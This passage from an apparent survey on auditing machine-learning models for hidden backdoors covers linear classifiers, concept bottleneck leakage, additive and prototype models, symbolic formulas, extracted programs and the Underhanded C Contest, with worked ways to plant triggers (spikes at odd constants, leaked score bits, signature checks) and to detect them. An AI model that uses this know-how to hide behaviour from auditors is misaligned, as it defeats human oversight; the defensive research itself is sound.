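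Limiting the size of a linear classifier's weights helps reveal a backdoor even when the classifier has room for one. Let γ be the largest distance that a linear classifier can keep between its boundary and every clean example. Manoj and Blum require scores of at least 1 on the correct side and weights of length at most 1/γ. A trigger of length γ can then change a score by at most 1, but moving an example from −1 to +1 requires a change of 2. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no allowed weights fit them all, so whoever is training the model can notice the problem, although a longer trigger could still go undetected.

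Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, found a similar effect in experiments. They trained several kinds of classifier, including linear ones, to separate pairs of image classes, and added mislabelled images with a small patch in one corner to the training data. A classifier had to become considerably more complex to learn the patch, and a strong enough penalty on complexity prevented this. At some settings, the backdoor failed while accuracy on clean images stayed high. This is encouraging for buyers who control training, but it doesn't protect a buyer who receives finished weights and never checks the penalty.

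### Correlated features

Now suppose the form asks for both annual and monthly income, and in ordinary applications the annual figure is always twelve times the monthly one. Only the sum of the two weights then affects the score, so weights of 4 and 0 give the same scores as 2 and 2, or 104 and −100. The last pair contains a trigger, because an applicant who overstates only the annual figure by $10,000 gains 0.05 × 104 = 5.2 points and always gets the loan. The closed-form bounds reveal it immediately because they depend on the size of the weights, not on the data.

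The squared penalty restores a single correct answer, weights of 2 and 2. Designers who want a sparse model often penalize the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. This rules out 104 and −100, but the sum is 4 whether the weights are 4 and 0 or 2 and 2, so the refit has no single correct answer. Adding a small squared penalty breaks the tie by giving weight to both features, which makes the model less sparse.

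Nearly identical features cause problems when the auditor has different data. A correlation of 0.99 between two features makes the standard errors of their weights about seven times as large, so the standard error of 0.1 in the earlier example becomes 0.7.

Real data can leave a trainer many linear models of similar accuracy to choose from. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, fitted linear models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Two of them had the same error rates, 32.7 percent in training and 33.4 percent in testing. One gave a weight of 0.5 to being 25 or younger and −16.4 to being 46 or older, while the other gave 10.3 and −9.9. Among models at most one percentage point less accurate than the best, one gave 17 percent of people a different prediction than the best model did, and 44 percent of people would get a different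 prediction from at least one of them.

The training objective, like correlated features, can let several linear models fit equally well. Marx and colleagues minimized the number of errors directly, a non-convex loss that can have many minimizers. A trainer who uses that objective could pick the model that favors a particular person, and refitting wouldn't prove that they had. The choice narrows as the best model becomes more accurate. By their bound, the share of predictions on which a competing model differs from the best one is at most twice the best model's error rate plus the allowed loss of accuracy. For a model with 5 percent error and a one-point allowance, that is 11 percent.

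### Features that another model computes

Many linear classifiers take features computed by a neural network as input. For example, Cinà and colleagues classified color photographs by training linear models on the output of AlexNet, an image network. Each weight in such a model applies to a feature that may have no simple description, and a reviewer can't tell whether that feature should affect the classification.

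The closed-form results still hold, but they apply to changes in the computed features. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses them to train a network against the worst shift of a given size in the input to its linear last layer. Extending such a guarantee to the original image requires a limit on how far a small change in the image can move the features.

A model can have a backdoor in its features even if its last layer was trained correctly. The random-features backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues works whatever weights the last layer has, so refitting that layer confirms only that the company trained it correctly.

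### Exact sums of whole numbers

Some questions remain hard even when the features are yes-or-no answers, such as whether a given feature can ever affect the decision. In the rule "approve if 6x₁ + 10x₂ + 14x₃ + x₄ is at least 17", x₄ matters only when the other terms add up to exactly 16, which happens when x₁ and x₂ are yes and x₃ is no. If the threshold were 18, the other terms would have to add up to 17. That is impossible because they are all even, so x₄ would never matter despite its nonzero weight.

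When a linear model has hundreds of weights with many digits each, deciding whether a feature ever affects the decision means solving a subset-sum problem. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) uses subset sum to prove that it is hard to check whether a set of features settles the decision on every input. An auditor can avoid the question by treating every feature with a nonzero weight as one that might matter. A single linear rule also cannot hide an approval by requiring an exact sum, as three neurons in a one-hidden-layer network can. Setting every answer to its more favorable value gives the highest score, so if the rule approves any input, it approves that one.

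Some checks that are easy for one linear rule become computationally hard when a second is added. With one rule, an auditor can quickly check whether changing certain features could flip a decision by adding up the lowest and highest contributions those features can make. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that finding k features whose changes can flip a decision is NP-complete if the altered input must also pass another linear test, such as a bank's filter for unusual applications. *What makes an Ensemble (Un)Interpretable?* (2025) proves that when a model combines two linear classifiers, checking whether particular answers guarantee a decision is coNP-complete. One classifier can require a sum to be at least T and the other at most T, so together they can single out the inputs whose sum is exactly T.

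## Models built to be interpretable

A linear model's weights are hard to judge if its features have no clear meaning, so designers of interpretable models use parts that a person can name or draw. This makes a model easier to read, but it limits the behaviors that can be hidden in it only if the restriction applies to every step from input to decision.

### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network gives each concept on a list a score between 0 and 1, and a second predictor makes the decision from those scores alone. At the bank, the list might contain "steady income", "low debt" and eight other concepts. A loan officer can read the ten scores, overwrite one that is wrong and rerun the second predictor.

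The concept scores usually carry more information than their names suggest, a problem called leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts alone can't distinguish them. But if the first stage scores fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs, the second stage can tell them apart by comparing the scores.

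Ten 16-bit scores can carry 160 bits, while ten yes-or-no answers carry only 10. If the first bit of each score determines which way it rounds, the first stage can use the other 15 to pass 150 bits to the second without changing any rounded answer. A dishonest trainer needs only one of those bits. The first network could recognize a trigger and use the last bit of one score as a signal to approve. This would change the score by about 0.000015, and the loan officer would still see ten correct concepts. A neural network in the second stage could react to such a small change, but a linear model would need an enormous weight, which an auditor would notice.

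### Experiments on leakage

Leakage can occur even when the trainer is honest and the first stage hasn't been trained on the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to predict whether a digit was odd or even from those two scores. The correct answer for both concepts was always no, so the correct answers carried no information about parity. The second network was still right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it also carries information about the rest of the image.

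In another of their experiments, the label was positive when at least two of three independent random numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. A network given the true signs of those two numbers reached an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A concept model with both stages trained together reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third number.

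Rounding concept scores to yes-or-no answers reduces leakage but doesn't always eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts, each recording only which side of a random plane an image fell on. With 100 of them, yes-or-no answers predicted parity with 78 percent accuracy and unrounded scores with 92 percent, so the length of the concept list matters too.

Havasi and colleagues measured how leakage affects the concepts themselves. One of their datasets has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts about traits such as wing color.

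| What the second stage receives | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, with the stages trained separately | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Scores, with the stages trained together and little weight on the concepts | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no answers | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no answers, each predicted with the help of earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model in the second row identifies species well but almost never gets every concept right. This measure is strict, since a model that was 94 percent accurate on each concept would also score 0.1 percent if its errors were independent. A clearer sign of leakage appeared when the experimenters replaced predicted concepts with the correct ones. The models with yes-or-no answers improved, but those whose second stage had learned from the first stage's scores got worse, because the correction erased information they relied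 on.

Havasi and colleagues' yes-or-no models draw 200 random sets of answers according to the concept probabilities, instead of rounding each probability, and average the resulting predictions. Small differences in the probabilities can therefore still affect the output, but the second stage can't amplify them. Apart from sampling noise, changing one concept's probability by 0.01 changes the final probability by at most 0.01.

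More recent work tries to measure leakage directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that supports the label "male" by encoding a basketball team's name in the score for "young". The paper measures leakage by comparing how well the learned scores and the true concepts predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more information predicted concepts carry about the label than their true values do. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, two designs that represent each concept with several numbers scored about 0.1, and a fourth design scored 0.002. The fourth score is so low because that model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, which means the concepts don't explain its decisions.

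These measures are averages over ordinary inputs, so a signal that the first stage sends only on a rare trigger would hardly affect them.

### What rounding leaves unrestricted

With ten yes-or-no concepts, the second stage has only 1,024 possible inputs, so an auditor can list its decision for each one. With 112 concepts, it has about 5 × 10^33 possible inputs, which is too many to list, but if the second stage is linear, the auditor can read its weights instead.

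But the first stage is still an unrestricted network. It could contain a signature check that changes "steady income" from no to yes whenever an application carries a valid signature. The second stage would then apply the correct rule to a false answer.

Any yes-or-no classifier can be written as a concept bottleneck model. For example, naming the output of the bank's backdoored classifier "creditworthy" and adding the rule "approve if creditworthy" produces a concept bottleneck model with a single rounded concept and no extra information passing between the stages. This model still has the original backdoor. As a class, concept bottleneck models are therefore no more restricted than the networks inside them.

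Named concepts give people something to check. If the model marks an applicant as having "steady income" but the applicant's payslips show otherwise, the bank can catch the error without understanding the network. The bank can't check "creditworthy" this way. If the bank also bought the network for each concept from a different supplier, a single dishonest supplier could help only applicants who were one concept short of approval.

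Published backdoor experiments have also targeted the second stage. *CAT* (2024) describes attacks that plant a combination of concepts as a trigger during training. The resulting models perform well on clean data but tend to predict the attacker's chosen class when the combination appears. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) studies the same threat and proposes a defense. If a model has few concepts and rounds their values, a list of all its decisions would include the one for the planted combination, though the auditor would still have to recognize that decision as wrong. The list would not reveal an attack on the first stage.

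### Additive models

An additive model restricts the whole path from input to decision. Each feature has its own curve, and the score is the sum of the curves' values and a constant:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Hastie and Tibshirani introduced the general form, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes later versions that use boosting or small neural networks to fit the curves.

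Because each curve depends on only one feature, an input can reach the highest point of every curve at once. The largest possible score is therefore

b + max f₁ + max f₂ + … + max fₙ.

If some combinations of features are impossible, this is only an upper limit. Suppose a bank's model has b = −0.3 and these invented curves:

| Feature | Lowest value of curve | Highest value of curve | Sample applicant |
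|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Amount requested | −1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Existing debt | −1.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Time in current job | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Scores range from −6.0 to 3.1, and the model refuses the sample applicant, who scores −0.8. Changing the requested amount can raise that score by at most 0.7, so no amount would get this application approved. If a dishonest trainer had added a spike of 7 points at $25,013.72, the highest value of the amount curve would be about 7 instead of 0.8.

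The auditor has to find the true extremes, which a plot may miss. Requests of up to $100,000 can take about ten million values in cents, and a computer can check them all in seconds. A plot of 1,000 evenly spaced points would space them $100 apart and could easily miss the spike. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) warn against relying on samples for this reason. They use a verifier, a program that can prove that a curve stays above a given level throughout a range. Repeating the proof at different levels narrows down the curve's minimum.

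*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty of finding a curve's extremes depends on the inputs and the type of curve. If each feature has a short list of possible values, the auditor can try them all. The extremes of splines, which are polynomial pieces joined together, are also easy to find because a formula gives them. But if neural networks or boosted trees define the curves and the inputs are continuous or very finely divided, deciding whether changing a few features can flip a decision is NP-complete. A single number can encode a long string of bits, so even a curve over one feature can contain a hard search problem. Rounding the inputs to a short list of values, as many additive models already do, removes this difficulty. The rounded model is equivalent to a linear classifier with one yes-or-no feature for each listed value, so a defender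 can also relearn it efficiently.

### The cost of pairwise terms

Many additive models include terms for pairs of features, so that the effect of a large request can depend on income. These terms can improve accuracy, but n features have n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, as *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) notes. With 20 features, a person could have to inspect 190 surfaces as well as 20 curves. *BAM* (2026) observes that complicated surfaces are hard to interpret and limits each one to an ellipse, whose shape a person can read from its parameters.

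Pairwise terms also make the simple bound less precise. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, give an example with three yes-or-no features, in which one term uses x₁ and x₂ and another uses x₂ and x₃. When x₁ and x₃ are both 1, the terms are:

| x₂ | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 either way, but the separate minimums add up to −4 and the separate maximums add up to 6. An auditor using these bounds could raise a false alarm but would never miss a real change.

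Finding the exact extremes can be infeasible. Suppose each pairwise term adds one point when its two yes-or-no features differ. Maximizing the score then means dividing the features into two groups so that as many of the model's pairs as possible are split between them. This is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision can be as hard for these models as for general neural networks, even if each term combines only a constant number of features.

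The problem remains manageable if the interactions form small separate groups. If income interacts only with the requested amount, and debt only with time in the job, the auditor can find the extremes of each pair's combined contribution and add them to get an exact total. Refaeli and colleagues tested a method based on this on nine datasets, searching for the smallest guaranteeing set when the other features could change only slightly. It took an average of 40 seconds to about 14 minutes per input, depending on the dataset. Overlapping interactions merge into larger groups, and the method had much more difficulty when terms combined four features.

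### Prototype models

A prototype model compares parts of an input with stored examples and bases its decision on the similarity scores. If the input is a photograph, a person can view each matching pair of image patches. A neural network converts each patch into a list of numbers, and the similarity score measures how closely two lists align, so patches that look unrelated to a person can count as nearly identical. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced the stored examples in a bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars. After further training, one version still identified 85.7 percent of test birds correctly, compared with 87.2 percent for the original. In another version, the strongest evidence for one species was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

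Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in prototype models that classified skin lesions and bone X-rays. A small patch in the image changed the diagnosis about 85 percent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about five percentage points. In one type of attack, the model displayed nearly the same evidence for the patched image as for the original, so the explanation concealed the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek expect backdoors in concept bottleneck models to be easier to discover, because a person can compare a named concept with the image.

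### Correction by a person

Designers reply that people can correct these models while using them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because concept lists are usually incomplete. A model with no concept for scales, for example, needs some other way to recognize reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga recommends training models to decide well when an expert supplies all the concepts, and testing whether their decisions improve as the expert supplies more of them. For prototype models, Baniecki and Biecek mention ProtoPDebug, a framework for correcting them with human feedback.

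Testing how well a model responds to correction would, like other average measures, miss a rare trigger, but correction itself can be a strong defense. If a loan officer fills in all ten yes-or-no concepts by hand, the first network no longer affects the decision, and the bank relies only on the 1,024 decisions it has already checked. However, the officer then does most of the model's work. Correcting only the answers that look wrong takes less effort, but it stops a trigger only if someone reviews the application that contains it.

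Correcting every named concept does not rule out a hidden behavior if other information can reach the second stage. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no values to make up for missing concepts, with 100 of them in the bird model. Corrections still worked well in their experiments, but a dishonest trainer could put a trigger in the unnamed values. Their design also lets the user estimate those values from the named concepts instead of the input, which closes the side channel but loses the accuracy it added.

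## Formulas and programs in place of weights

Concept bottleneck and prototype models still contain a neural network that nobody can read. A more radical proposal is to replace the entire network with a formula or short program that a person can follow and a proof tool can process. An auditor can do much more with a formula or program than with a list of weights, but even a very short program can make its behavior depend on a condition that nobody knows how to meet.

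### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for both the form and the constants of a formula that fits data, whereas ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts only the constants. For example, given measurements of planets' masses, distances and gravitational forces, symbolic regression should ideally find F = G·m₁m₂/r² (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022, *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*).

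Genetic programming, the best-known method, represents each formula as a tree, with operations such as + and × at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. It starts with random trees, replaces and recombines their parts at random, measures how well the new trees fit the data, and mostly keeps the better ones for the next round.

Virgolin and Pissis prove that finding the best formula is NP-hard, even if addition is the only operation and there is only one data point. For example, if the inputs are 6, 10 and 15, the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ exactly fits an output of 31, but no sum of these inputs, even with repetitions, fits an output of 29. Deciding whether a sum that fits exists is the unbounded subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) criticizes this proof as limited and reaches the same conclusion from a graph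 problem.

This difficulty affects whoever searches for the formula, not the auditor, who receives a finished one. In practice, searches use heuristics that may miss the best formula. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) ran 25 methods 30 times each on 24 datasets, and no method was best on all of them. Twelve of the datasets came from scientific laws and observed regularities, but only one method recovered a known law, Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and their pulsation period. Newer methods are hard to compare because, as *ERBench* (2026) points out, developers can now see the test data of the field's standard benchmark.

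One of the formulas illustrates what an auditor gains from being able to read a model. For Kepler's data on six planets, the closest match to the true law was

1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

where a is a planet's distance from the sun and the result is its orbital period, both in standardized units. The fit was almost perfect. But tanh never exceeds 1, so the predicted period levels off for distant planets. Converted back to years, the formula gives about 37 years for Uranus, which actually takes 84. Nobody planted this error, and no test on the six planets would expose it, but anyone who knows the shape of tanh can see it in the formula.

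### A spike in a formula

Suppose a dishonest company sells a bank this formula, where i is an applicant's income and a the amount requested, both in dollars:

score = 0.00002·i − 0.00002·a − 0.5 + 5·exp(−(1000·(a − 25013.72))²).

The last term adds 5 points to a request for exactly $25,013.72, which guarantees approval. For a request one cent higher or lower, it adds less than 10^-42.

An auditor can find the spike with interval arithmetic, which replaces each input with a range and computes the range of every part of the formula. If a runs from 0 to 100,000, then a − 25013.72 runs from −25,013.72 to 74,986.28. Its square can be as low as 0, so the exponential can be as high as 1, and the last term can add up to 5 points. To locate the spike, the auditor splits the range of amounts in half and repeats the calculation for each half. The bound is practically zero in the half without the spike,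 so 24 rounds narrow ten million possible amounts to one.

Like the separate bounds for pairwise terms in additive models, interval bounds can be too wide but never too narrow. The method treats each appearance of a variable as independent, so for x − x with x between 0 and 1, it gives a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the input ranges tightens the bounds, but halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces about a million combinations to check.

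The constant 25013.72 is also suspicious because it has seven significant digits, while the others have one. If the auditor rounds every constant to three significant digits, it becomes 25,000, and the spike moves to a common loan amount, where ordinary testing would find it. But an odd constant doesn't prove tampering. One of the formulas in Aldeia and colleagues' benchmark contains 163.992 and 106.737, which came from fitting data.

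### How many bits a secret trigger needs

The company could spread the digits of 25013.72 over several constants, but it couldn't eliminate them. In general, a trigger made of r random bits needs a program of about r bits, because there are too few short programs to cover all the possible triggers.

Fewer than 2^(L+1) programs have at most L bits. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the clean program is fixed before the trigger is chosen at random, and each permitted backdoored program differs from the clean one on at most a share ε of inputs. Together, the backdoored programs of at most L bits therefore differ from it on less than 2^(L+1)·ε of the inputs. If ε is 2^-100 and programs have at most 80 bits, the chance that any of them works for the random trigger is less than 2^-19, or about one in 500,000, so a defender who accepts every program would almost always win.

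A formula with ten three-digit constants is too small to contain a typical 128-bit key, because the constants hold only about 100 bits in total and also have to fit the data. A page of code can easily contain one, since 128 bits take up only 32 hexadecimal characters.

The counting argument covers only triggers drawn at random. If a program's own logic determines the trigger, the trigger can be much longer than the program. One example is the rule "approve if x³ + y³ + z³ = 42", where x, y and z are whole numbers and may be negative. Nobody knew whether any numbers satisfied it until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three 17-digit numbers that do, after more than a million hours of computing time. Writing those numbers down takes about 170 bits, while the rule takes about a dozen symbols.

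An attacker who uses such a rule must do the same search as anyone else. A signature check lets its maker skip that search, but the program must then contain a public key, which is typically at least a few hundred bits long. A strict length limit therefore restricts behavior that depends on a secret key much more than behavior that is merely rare.

### Copying a network into a tree or a program

A designer can train a network first and then copy its behavior into a form that is easier to check. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this for policies, which choose an action at each step of a game or a control task. Their method, VIPER, produces a decision tree:

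1. The network plays, and VIPER records the situations it meets and the actions it chooses.
2. VIPER trains a tree on these records.
3. The tree plays, and the network supplies the action it would have chosen in each situation the tree reaches.
4. VIPER adds these examples to the records and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best one.

The third step is necessary because the tree's mistakes lead to situations the network would never have reached. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where the worst action would have very bad results, so the tree doesn't use up questions on choices that hardly matter.

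Bastani and colleagues prove a guarantee for a more general version of the method. Over T steps, the copy's total reward is at most about T·ε lower than the network's, where ε is the average weighted error in imitating it. The proof needs a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so the guarantee motivates VIPER but doesn't cover it. It also bounds only the loss in total reward, so it wouldn't rule out bad behavior in a very rare situation.

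A decision tree with 769 nodes achieved a perfect score on the video game Pong, using the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs. An earlier imitation method needed 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues then measured how far each of five game situations could change before the tree chose a different action. Each measurement took less than three seconds. For a neural network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of these situations and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

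They also extracted a tree with 31 nodes for a simplified version of Pong. It played perfectly in tests, but the logic solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The original network doesn't fail there, so copying it into a tree had introduced the flaw. Adding one question at the top of the tree fixed it, and Z3 then proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses.

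A proof about the copy doesn't extend to the network, so a buyer has to use the copy for the proof to apply. Copying may also remove a backdoor, as relearning does, if the trigger never comes up during play. But a tree that a computer can check may be too large for a person to follow. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through the decisions of such deep trees.

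In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted Python programs from small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state. In a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough to represent two bits. One bit was the current digit of the sum and the other was the carry. The method tabulated how each new pair of digits changed these bits and searched for the shortest formulas that matched the table. The resulting program, about a dozen lines long, uses the addition method taught in schools. They then used Dafny, a proof tool, to confirm that the program adds all binary numbers correctly, including those they never tested.

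The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. It failed when the hidden states were too noisy to sort into clean clusters or when the network stored continuous quantities. The networks were also tiny by modern standards, with hidden states of at most 81 numbers.

### Programs that language models write

Language models can write a policy directly as a program, without copying a neural network. In early systems of this kind, the model also had to guess the program's numerical constants, according to *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025). The system in that paper and the one in *Code to Control* (2026) use the language model to write the program's structure and numerical optimization to set the constants.

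Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, checked the results most thoroughly. They had a language model write Python programs that control a simulated steel mill, where each pass through the rollers makes a slab thinner. Their audit combined interval analysis, proofs with Z3 and random tests, and took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. For all 174 programs, Z3 proved that no pass makes the slab thinner than the target, exceeds the allowed reduction or requests a negative one.

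The best program still had a hidden behavior. On a job with a target thickness of 2 mm, it reached 5.400015 mm when the largest allowed reduction was 3.4 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was 15 nanometers too much for a final pass, so the program requested a 0.5 mm pass instead. The simulated mill ignores passes below 1 mm, so the thickness didn't change, and the program repeated the request until time ran out. It stalled on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs.

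The code was readable and every proof about it was correct, but none of the eleven properties in the audit required the program to make progress. Siboni and colleagues note that one more line in the specification would have exposed the stall. Their audit tool also had errors. An early version kept outdated values for code it couldn't translate, so its proofs that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction were invalid for 63 programs. These included the best program, which violates that property.

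### What human reviewers can miss

The Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write short, readable code that secretly misbehaves. In 2015, the task was to write part of a detector for nuclear disarmament inspections. The code had to compare a warhead's radiation measurements with a reference pattern and answer yes or no, while secretly accepting certain fakes. The organizer's report, *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016), describes more than 40 entries. About a third relied on a value called "not a number", which results from calculations such as 0/0. Checking whether this value is below a threshold always returns false, so a program that rejects scores below the threshold will accept it.

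The winning program, by Linus Åkesson, has 66 lines and contains no secret constant and no suspicious branch. One file defines a number type called float_t as 8 bytes long, while another uses a standard library's definition, which is 4 bytes. When the first file passes the measurements to the second, the second misreads them. It reads only the first half of the list, and it compresses the differences between values, so that 10 becomes about 2.6 and 1,000 becomes about 4.5. A country could remove most of the plutonium from a warhead and add another radiation source that shows up only in the second half of the list. The total would look normal, and the comparison would succeed.

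The counting argument doesn't protect against this trick, because the trigger is a simple kind of fake rather than a random string. A tool would do better than a reader, since it can easily verify that both files give float_t the same meaning. A language that allows only one definition per name would prevent the trick.

The contest's winning entry shows that a flaw can look innocent in 66 lines, but the contest is little evidence of how often a careful review would miss one. The judges first read each entry without its explanation, but they knew that every entry contained a flaw, and the report doesn't include how often they found it. In *Hack-a-Vote*, Bannet, Price and colleagues (2004) found that bugs were easy to plant in a voting program of about 2,000 lines and difficult to detect in an audit.

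### Loops, and what makes checking possible again

For programs with unlimited loops, no tool can replace the human reviewer in every case. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any given loan program ever approves anyone. For any program P, we could write a loan program that runs P and then approves the applicant if P finishes. This program approves someone exactly when P finishes. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that no program has.

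Removing loops isn't enough if inputs can be whole numbers of any size. A rule like the one about three cubes needs no loop, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution.

| Restrictions on the program | Can a tool always determine whether a trigger exists? |
|---|---|
| None | No, by Rice's theorem |
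| No loops | No, if inputs can be arbitrarily large whole numbers |
| No loops, bounded whole-number inputs | Yes, but it may take exponential time |
| The same, with few inputs, few branches and no multiplication of inputs by each other | Yes, usually quickly |

The third row includes every 3-SAT formula, so an attacker can still hide a trigger behind a one-way function. The size limit in the last row prevents this. A program with ten yes-or-no tests has at most 1,024 paths, and the tool only has to solve a few linear conditions on each path.

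A loop with a fixed limit is also acceptable, because a tool can write out each iteration as separate code. But some tasks need more than a fixed-limit loop. *DiPRL* (2026), a method for learning programs in a language without loops, may produce a readable but inferior program when the best strategy requires a loop.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent proofs about particular ones. The binary adder that Michaud and colleagues extracted contains a loop, and they proved it correct. A bank could therefore allow loops if it requires the supplier to deliver a proof with each program. Checking a finished proof is fast, and the supplier has the harder task of finding it. The bank still has to decide which properties the proof must cover.

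## Whether any auditable class is accurate enough to compete

A bank can insist on a model that it knows how to audit, but that model may make more mistakes than an unrestricted network would. A class of models is competitive on a task if its best members match the accuracy of the best models of any kind while using a similar amount of computation. Auditable models come close to this standard on tables of data but fall well short on photographs. For language models, there is no proof that an auditor would find a hidden trigger, even in the designs that are easiest to read.

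### Tables of data

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053 candidates. According to *Position* (2026), 30 of the 51 are yes-or-no tasks, eight have more than two classes and 13 involve predicting a number. *TabArena* rates the models with the Elo system from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91 percent of datasets, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

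| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and combined | How far the best method's error is below this model's | Seconds per 1,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1,246 | 1,569 | 6.4% | 10.26 |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,206 | 1,532 | 8.3% | 2.64 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model | 1,202 | 1,292 | 14.4% | 0.20 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,201 | 14.9% | 0.77 |
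| Linear model | 856 | 919 | 30.6% | 0.17 |

The last two columns describe the tuned versions, which combine the results of many settings. By these ratings, the additive model would beat boosted trees on about one dataset in five, and the linear model on about one in 35. The differences in error are less striking. If the best method on a yes-or-no task had an AUC of 0.900 and every model fell short by its average amount, the neural network would reach 0.893, boosted trees 0.891, the additive model 0.883 and the linear model 0.856.

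With default settings, the additive model and LightGBM are practically tied. Tuning and combining add 326 points to LightGBM but only 90 to the additive model. A bank that doesn't want to tune its model could do better with CatBoost, another kind of boosted trees, which scores 1,432 with default settings. Computing time is no obstacle to using the additive model, which makes predictions about 13 times as fast as LightGBM.

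Combining additive models can remove the structure that makes them auditable. Averaging their scores gives another additive model, but averaging their probabilities doesn't, because a probability is a nonlinear function of the score. Even the default versions in this benchmark combine eight fits, so a bank that wants one additive model should expect slightly less accuracy than the table shows. An EBM can also include pairwise terms, but with rounded inputs a defender can still relearn it and flag random triggers, so it is provably auditable, at least for that task.

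In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) recommends readable models over opaque ones with explanations added afterward. Rudin argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the features are meaningful and the data well prepared. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offenses predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used. The list is a tiny decision tree, so an auditor can check every path in it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box.

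The benchmark supports Rudin on some datasets but not as a general rule. An EBM came first on two of the 51 datasets, and a linear model on none. Foundation models came first on 29. These are large networks, already trained on many other tables, that can make predictions for a new one without adjusting their weights. None of them existed in 2018, so the competition has become harder since Rudin wrote. Erickson and colleagues didn't test single trees, which would probably rate below the random forest.

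In Rudin's favor, the benchmark leaves out much of an analyst's work. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that designing better features could change the ranking, although better features can help complex models too. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* says that most people never try to build a readable model. A bank can easily try by fitting a readable model and a complex one to its own applications and comparing their AUC. If the complex model scores 0.01 higher, the bank can decide whether being able to audit the model is worth giving that up.

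### Photographs

Certified Lipschitz networks are provably auditable, but only against changes smaller than the certified distance. Brau and colleagues note that computing a certificate takes just one run of the network, so the main drawback is lower accuracy. On ImageNet, the largest network by Hu and colleagues reaches 57.0 percent accuracy, well below the roughly 76 percent of ResNet-50, an ordinary network from 2015 with about an eightieth as many parameters. The best ordinary networks exceed 90 percent.

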